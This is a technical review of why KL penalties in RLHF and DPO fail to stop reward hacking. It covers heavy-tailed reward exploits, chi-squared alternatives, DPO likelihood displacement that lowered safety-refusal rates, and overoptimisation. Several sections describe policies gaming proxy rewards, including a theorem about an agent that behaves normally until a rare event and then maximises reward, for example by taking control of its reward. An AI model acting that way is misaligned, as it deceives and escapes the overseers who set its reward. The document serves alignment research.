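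Samples of this size provide little information about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, and the worked example depends on events as rare as one in 100 million. The team therefore also ran an adversarial search, which changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best string from the search on Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and had a log-probability of −1,340 under Llama.

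A policy that produced the string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. (The paper gives 0.02571, which doesn't match its own factors.) At a β of 0.02, the penalty would be 14 times the gain in reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

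The search therefore found no exploit with low KL divergence from the reference, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. It also measured the proxy reward, not the error. A light-tailed proxy usually means a light-tailed error, but a heavy-tailed error could cancel a heavy-tailed true reward.

### Would training find such a policy?

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but not that training reaches them. PPO can reinforce only responses that it samples. If a kind of response has a probability of one in 100 million, two million samples have about a 2% chance of including it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, which could still allow the true reward to rise. They worry more about code that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target. Using an informal toy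 model, they argue that once the proxy reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further within the target is to make the exploits more extreme and let other responses get worse.

Bounded rewards rule out unlimited gains at a small KL divergence. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in expected reward to R √(KL/2). With a range of 10, the policy in the example, at 0.0105 nats from the reference, could gain at most 0.73. Rewards are technically bounded for any language model with a limited context, because it can process only finitely many inputs, but a bound in the millions offers no practical protection.

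Developers can clip rewards to a narrower range, which is common in training on Atari games. But clipping is risky when the true reward has extreme values. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and clipping would give a trading agent the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit.

### A penalty on the probability ratio itself

The χ² divergence (chi-squared) makes large increases in rare responses much more expensive:

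χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]² = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. A response that has become 100,000 times as likely enters the KL average as 11.5 and the χ² average as 100,000. The policy that answers C a tenth of the time has a smaller KL than the intended optimum at β = 0.5, but its χ² is 9.8, compared with 1.4 for the optimum.

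The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the reward. Let m and σ be the average and standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. Then

E_π[r] − m = Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)(r − m)

≤ √(Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)²) × √(Σ π_ref (r − m)²) = σ √χ².

The first step is valid because both models' probabilities sum to one, so subtracting m changes nothing. The result holds for heavy tails as long as the variance is finite. The t^(−2) tail just fails this condition, but a t^(−3) tail starting at t = 1 meets it, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A gain of 10 then requires a χ² of at least 133, although the KL required can still be arbitrarily small.

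A χ² penalty also changes the form of the optimal policy. If training maximises E_π[r] − β χ², setting the derivative to zero gives

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) max(r(y) − λ, 0)/(2β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probabilities now grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the previous section's example, the reward model gave the harmful response C a score of 3 when its true reward was −3, and no KL penalty lifted the average true reward above 0.18. With a χ² penalty and β = 0.051, the policy answers B 97% of the time and C 3% of the time, for a true reward of 0.88. The example suits χ² because C starts out 99 times rarer than B. If the reference model produced both equally often, either penalty would leave the policy favouring C.

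### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to give a guarantee about the true reward. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. For every policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

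(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step to the proxy minus ρ times the true reward. That difference has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. The guarantee does not assume independence and holds even when errors on rare responses are very large.

In the example with the wrongly scored C, the correlation is still 0.82 because C is so rare. For the policy with β = 0.051, the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.50, and the actual rise is 0.79. However, for every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound isn't positive for any policy. A developer also has to estimate ρ, which requires some measurement of the true reward.

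They tested the penalty on a chatbot and in several simulators, each with a proxy reward that training could exploit. For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight, with glucose and traffic scores in thousands.

| Training | Chatbot | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
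| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| KL on visited states and actions | – | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| χ² on visited states and actions | – | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |

For the chatbot, either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. Scores with χ² varied less (a standard deviation of 0.07), and χ² worked over a wider range of penalty weights. This is modest support for χ² in RLHF. A later section covers training on fixed preference data with a χ² penalty.

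### Penalising where an agent ends up

The simulators show a larger difference between penalising an agent's actions and penalising the states it reaches. In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions alone failed to improve on the reference policy, whose score is below zero, while penalising visited states and actions together moved the score about a third of the way to zero.

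Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies visit over time. They can't compute the divergence between two occupancy measures exactly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and use its output to estimate the log-ratio. They also prove that no penalty on action distributions gives a general guarantee. For a very broad class of divergences that includes KL and χ², and for any scaling of the penalty with the divergence, they can construct an environment in which a policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

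The distinction disappears for an ordinary chatbot, because the model answers once and the state is just the user's prompt, which the model doesn't choose. Treating each token as an action makes no difference for KL, since only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. The distinction could matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their actions affect what they see next. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy tails are still a problem when KL is measured between visited states.

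### Follow-ups on heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limit:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_π[(π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α − 1)].

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. For every order above 1, a fixed divergence provably limits the gain in reward if, under the reference policy, the chance that the reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/k)^θ), for some positive k and θ. Tails with θ below 1 are heavy, but still much thinner than a power law. For power laws, Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a limit if the order is high enough. An order of 3 is enough for a t^(−2) tail.

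Best-of-n sampling has some protection because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues show that, under the same tail assumption, its reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ).

Their first training experiment deliberately made the reward's tails heavy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model, raising the magnitude of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates extreme scores. With a KL penalty, the policy's scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off. However, all runs used the same penalty coefficient (β = 1), and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come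 from a stronger penalty.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it the policy's response tokens without the prompt. Such attacks can produce nonsense that scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. Training can therefore find extreme scores that nobody added by hand. But in normal RLHF the reward model also receives the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such scores are in practice.

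Theory for learning under a KL penalty still mostly excludes heavy-tailed noise. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees that hold even when the learner can't represent the reward exactly, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case for future work.

### A reference model that can't rule things out

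Changing the divergence doesn't help if the reference model is a poor guide to acceptable behaviour. Developers usually want a policy to stay close to what trusted people would do, but the reference model only imitates those people. Training on their text keeps KL(people‖reference) small, which guarantees that the reference model rarely gives low probability to things they do. A small KL in this direction is much weaker protection against the reference model giving too much probability to things they wouldn't do.

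In the three-response example, suppose people never answer C. The reference model gives C a probability of 0.001, so KL(people‖reference) is only 0.001 nats. The policy that answers C a tenth of the time is 0.37 nats from the reference model, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that this last divergence can be infinite however small the other two are.

They then argue that a very careful imitator would make the problem worse in new situations. Their imitator, ξ, is an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data, each expressed as a program. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight, in line with Occam's razor. It then updates the weights as data arrives.

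Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one with an extra instruction: once E happens, do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Until E happens the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the imitator must give the new behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) when E occurs. A policy π that follows the instruction therefore has a divergence of at most

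KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ log 2 nats, with Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function and v is the level of reward that the policy exceeds. The term K(vξ) covers a number that the program needs in its search, namely v times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the search procedure itself and doesn't depend on the event or the amount of data. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

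A policy can thus wait for a simple unprecedented event and then switch to maximising reward, with only a one-time increase in KL divergence, even if the people being imitated would never do this. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the increase would be 693 nats. That is far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler's team allowed for a short continuation, but the theorem concerns an agent's whole lifetime. If an agent were allowed 10 nats per response and could carry over what it didn't use, it would have enough after 70 responses.

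More training data barely helps. It improves the imitator in familiar situations, but the policy needs only one simple event that hasn't happened yet to behave badly while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the training data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL budget that would keep the policy safe grows just as slowly.

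The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer can run, and it doesn't show that PPO would find the policy. The policy becomes a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is capable enough to achieve it, for example by taking control of how people assign its reward.

### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as both the reference model and the environment. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a sentiment classifier gave the policy a reward from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

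They first tried a constant penalty, as in standard RLHF, but could not tune it. Either the policy found a high-reward strategy and the penalty stopped mattering, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget, which they raised gradually to 10 or 20 nats.

The trained teacher mostly said nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it at the start to establish the pattern. After a few silent turns, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added little KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less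 consistently.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared the resulting conversations in pairs. It chose the untrained reference model's teaching over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons, and over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. It also rated the 20-nat policy's teaching as simpler and more predictable than the reference model's in 96% of comparisons.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly respond to a student with silence even that often. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the reference model, which imitates humans. Their doubt is a plausible guess, because they did not measure how often such silence appears in Mixtral's training data.

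The experiment supports the idea that a policy can switch a predictive model into a simple, repetitive pattern with only a small KL divergence from the reference. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, because silence would be a simple strategy whatever the reward. The reward was also a poor measure of teaching, and the reference model hadn't been fine-tuned as an assistant.

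The results show why developers should look at total divergence as well as the average per token. Ten nats over a 256-token conversation is only 0.04 nats per token, which looks harmless. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the divergence budget, the divergence per token fell, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat policy and rose for the 20-nat policy.

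Using χ² instead of KL would penalise such a switch much more heavily. For a policy that produces only such one-in-22,000 conversations, the KL is 10 nats but the χ² is about 22,000. A χ² penalty would also block equally rare useful conversations, and Cohen and colleagues did not test one. They do show that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse than KL. It increases by the same amount whether probability moves to a common response or to one that the reference model gives zero probability, whereas KL is infinite in the second case.

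### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimum probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks for help.

For example, suppose one plausible explanation of the person's behaviour gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and another gives 0.92, 0.08 and 0. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability for each option, which gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 2% of the time. It never chooses C, because one plausible explanation gives C a probability of 0.

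If the cautious imitator's set of explanations includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. The set includes the true explanation with high probability if the imitator is slow enough to discard explanations. Requests for help also become rarer over time, because the sum of their cubed probabilities is finite.

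No one can yet run this method at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

The method could also hold back a very capable system. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the method works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. According to another reply, people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when reaching it takes steps they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They expect their method to allow somewhat better than human performance, but say that avoiding radically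 inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

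## Why does the penalty weaken when training on a fixed set of preferences?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same theoretical optimum as KL-regularised RLHF, but it computes log-ratios only for the responses in its recorded comparisons, so it never measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. When response w beat response l, let

h = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)).

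The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(βh) over the comparisons, where h is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the preferred response minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. If the data imply a reward gap of g between two responses, the loss is lowest at h = g/β. A larger β therefore holds the policy closer to the reference, but only if g is finite.

### When one response wins every time

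Suppose people prefer B to A 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39, and the dataset contains five comparisons of the two. If B wins four of them, the loss is lowest at βh = 1.39. But B has a 33% chance of winning all five. In that case, every increase in h lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite and the probability of A goes to zero whatever β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this problem to the reward that DPO implicitly uses, the log-odds of winning. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, and a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. They propose Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which uses the win probability itself as the reward. That can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty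 always has a finite reward to balance. The resulting loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO pulls h towards a fixed target and penalises overshooting it. If B wins four comparisons out of five, the opposing pulls partly cancel and h settles at 0.6/(2β). The table gives the probability of A after training, with C's probability held at 0.001. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.90.

| Loss and record | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
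|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, B wins 4 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| DPO, B wins 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, B wins 4 of 5 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| IPO, B wins 5 of 5 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair of responses, so unanimous records are common. Because a network shares parameters across prompts, conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the gap finite, but the loss does not guarantee this.

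This problem is less severe in ordinary RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the separate reward model underfits unanimous preferences, which keeps their rewards finite, so the KL penalty can counteract them. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this unintended protection.

The zeros in the table are limits that a finite training run never reaches. The DPO gradient shrinks as the gap grows, and by βh = 5 it is about 1% of its starting size. β therefore still affects where a run ends, partly because it determines when learning slows down. In a test with three responses and 18,000 training steps, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO put essentially all probability on the winning response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large.

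*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out a drawback of IPO's fixed target, which is the same for every pair whether one response is slightly better or far better. IPO also doesn't always prevent overfitting. In *POPri* (2025), which used preferences to train a generator of synthetic text, IPO overfitted and gave worse results than DPO.

### Responses that the loss never sees

Another weakness of IPO and DPO is that neither loss depends on the total probability of responses missing from the data. Suppose the dataset has two comparisons of A and B, and each wins once. Both losses are then lowest at h = 0, where the ratio of A to B is the same as in the reference model. The reference model meets this condition, and so does a policy that answers C 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% between A and B in that ratio. That policy is 6.8 nats from the reference. PPO would sample C and penalise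 the divergence, but the DPO loss is the same for both policies.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a response absent from the data gets no preference signal. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must sum to one and because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others through the network's shared parameters.

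The preferred response can even lose probability while the loss falls. If A drops from 0.90 to 0.0045 and B from 0.099 to 0.0099, the ratio of B to A rises by a factor of 20. At β = 0.5, the DPO loss for a comparison in which B was preferred to A falls from 0.69 to 0.20. Yet B is now a tenth as likely as before, and C's probability has risen to 0.986. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

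Displacement is most likely when the two responses are similar. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, and scores each next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on a one-token comparison moves the text vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. In a simplified example with one dimension, "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Teaching the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

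Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, first trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to harmless variants such as "yes". IPO produced similar displacement.

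### Training to refuse, and refusing less

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

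DPO reduced refusal rates on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the preference pairs. Training the models to prefer one refusal over the other made both less likely and shifted probability towards compliance.

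The team devised a similarity score to find the pairs responsible. To calculate it, they sum the model's internal vectors for each response's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. In separate tests on general preference data, subsets of 512 pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of preferred responses. The number of edits separating two responses did not predict the falls.

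Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when more pairs were kept, the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which directly raises the probability of preferred responses, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less than filtering did. Filtering out this much data suits a narrow goal like refusal better than general training, where discarding 95% of the pairs would lose much of what they were meant to teach.

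Displacement can be harmless. If the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is roughly the negative of the forward KL, −KL(π_ref‖π). Any movement away from the reference then lowers their average log-probability. A developer can therefore infer from a falling probability that the policy has moved, but not whether the responses that gained probability are any good.

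### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference policy. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin. They ran each method with seven values of β. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

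Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, as it does in ordinary RLHF. The win rates fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO,

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is again the square root of the reverse KL. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL itself. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

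With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually produced their best summaries 25% of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The smallest model reached a high KL and started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. These results are better evidence for IPO than the three-response test, though all the main runs used one summarisation task.

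For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting human choices was clearly related to the win rate, so they were of little help in deciding when to stop training. A penalty on response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't prevent the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy problem with a handful of possible sequences, to isolate the effect of missing responses. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, while the probabilities of the two compared sequences fell.

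### Why KL is too weak when the data have gaps

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty weakens partly because the algorithm uses the data badly, and not just because the data contain too little information. They say the KL divergence is a poor measure of how far to trust a reward learned from the reference model's responses.

Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on those responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a policy's responses is at most

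ε √(E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]).

The average inside the root, called the coverage coefficient, equals one plus the χ² divergence from the previous section. The average error could be as high as 3.3 times ε for the policy that answers C a tenth of the time, but only 1.5 times ε for the intended optimum at β = 0.5, even though the optimum's KL is slightly larger.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which this difference matters. With 100 comparisons, it works as follows. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, a good answer and a bad answer 0.5% of the time each, and a useless answer otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for the good one and 0 for the other two. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The comparisons then fit equally well if the rewards of the good and bad answers are swapped. Suppose training settles on the swapped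 rewards:

| β | Chance of bad answer, KL | True reward, KL | Chance of bad answer, χ² + KL | True reward, χ² + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

No method can learn to give the good answer from these data, but always giving the safe one would yield a true reward of 0.5. With a KL penalty, the true reward never exceeds about 0.42, and at β = 0.1 it is already below the reference model's 0.26. The example also reproduces likelihood displacement, since at β = 0.1 the KL-regularised policy gives both answers in the data, the safe one and the useless one, less probability than the reference model does.

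### A one-line change to DPO

The right-hand columns of the table use the penalty behind χPO, Huang and colleagues' alternative to DPO. Writing z for π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO replaces log z in the DPO loss with

z + log z.

The new term z comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. A χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the DPO derivation then fails because the policy no longer determines the reward. The log z term keeps every probability positive. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal 21 and 485 million.

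The added term doesn't solve the problem of unanimous comparisons, because the loss could keep falling as the loser's log z goes to minus infinity. χPO therefore also clips the implied reward gap at 2R, beyond which the loss is flat. If B wins every comparison with A in the running example, with β = 0.5, R = 1 and C held at 0.001, training stops lowering A's probability at about 0.67 instead of driving it to zero.

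χPO comes with a guarantee. For any policy π* chosen for comparison, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

V e^(2R) √(C* log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, δ is the allowed chance of failure and V limits the implied reward gaps. This guarantee requires the data to cover only π*, whereas guarantees for DPO require it to cover every policy that training might consider. In the running example, the policy that always answers B has a coefficient of about 10, and the one that always answers C has a coefficient of 1,000. Matching the policy that always answers C to a given accuracy could therefore take 100 times as many comparisons.

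The guarantee holds only if the reference model generated the responses in the data, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the network can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty. For the bound to grow with the square root of C*, developers must also choose β to suit C*, which they don't know. Without that knowledge, the bound grows in proportion to C*. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5, so the result is more useful for describing how the error scales than for predicting the error in a real training run.

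Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task. They used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
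| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between the methods is within the margin of error. χPO degrades much less with long training or a badly chosen β. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where χPO's penalty is stronger and kept the policy much closer to the reference.

### When other models wrote the responses

Many preference datasets don't meet χPO's first condition. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from a range of models, including GPT-4, so the reference model's probabilities are a poor guide to which responses the data cover.

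*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) introduces a method called PEPO for this situation. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it assigns each option the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a quirk in one subset leads one policy to give a response a high probability, that response therefore gains little. The cautious imitator in the previous section also uses the lowest probability, but instead of rescaling, it uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking for help.

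The team trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against each initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. DPO improved for a few passes through the data, then declined sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select its best checkpoint. The table compares PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus an SFT term, each at its best checkpoint.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
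|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The results fit the theory, because the guarantees for χPO and for the SFT term rely on conditions that UltraFeedback doesn't meet. They don't establish that the mismatch caused the gap, since PEPO also benefits from combining several policies. Barla and colleagues tested matched data only in a small synthetic problem, not with language models. PEPO's own guarantee covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and the version in these experiments approximates the method they analysed by taking the lowest probability across the policies for each token. Splitting the data into too many subsets hurt performance, because each policy then learned from less data. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights that developers could train further.

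### What fresh responses can repair

A more direct remedy is to sample from the policy during training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes HyPO, which keeps the fixed comparisons but adds a reverse KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses, which need no labels. In the earlier example with one win each for A and B, the policy that answers C 99% of the time has a KL divergence of 6.8 nats, so it would now receive a penalty of 3.4 at β = 0.5. This restores the penalty on responses outside the data, but it doesn't indicate whether C is good.

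New labels provide that information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO when each round's comparisons are collected from the current policy. As the policy improves, its samples cover the optimal policy better, so the next round of comparisons is more informative. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of learners restricted to a fixed dataset. In its experiments, the on-policy runs improved steadily and outperformed the off-policy runs.

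But sampling from the policy doesn't guarantee useful comparisons. The refusal experiment used responses from the same model it trained, and refusals still collapsed because most pairs contrasted two similar responses. Razin and colleagues collected those pairs only once, before training. If they had sampled again as compliance became more common, more pairs would have contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, which is the comparison needed to train the model to refuse. Their experiment therefore shows that on-policy data can fail within a single round, but it doesn't test whether repeated rounds would fail.

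Repeated sampling also yields few labels for responses that the policy almost never produces. If the policy still answers C once in 1,000 samples, only about two in 1,000 new pairs will include C. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference optimisation as mainly reshaping what a model already does.

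## Why do the model's answers become less varied?

RLHF can also make a policy's answers less varied as they get better, even with fresh samples and labels. Researchers often measure this loss of variety with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers raised pass@1 but could lower pass@k.

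*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that, with typical settings, even a perfect optimiser would produce a policy whose answers vary little. Common alternative explanations are that the policy explores too little or that the penalty is badly tuned.

### What the optimal policy looks like

Their argument rests on the ratio formula from the first section:

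π_opt(y)/π_opt(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward one exp(Δr/β) times as likely as the other, where Δr is the reward gap. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, and a gap of 0.1 makes it more than 10^43 times as likely. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a gap of 0.2 gives the same factor of 22,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means people prefer the higher-reward response only 55% of the time. The policy can therefore give the same answer almost every time, even when people like another answer nearly as much.

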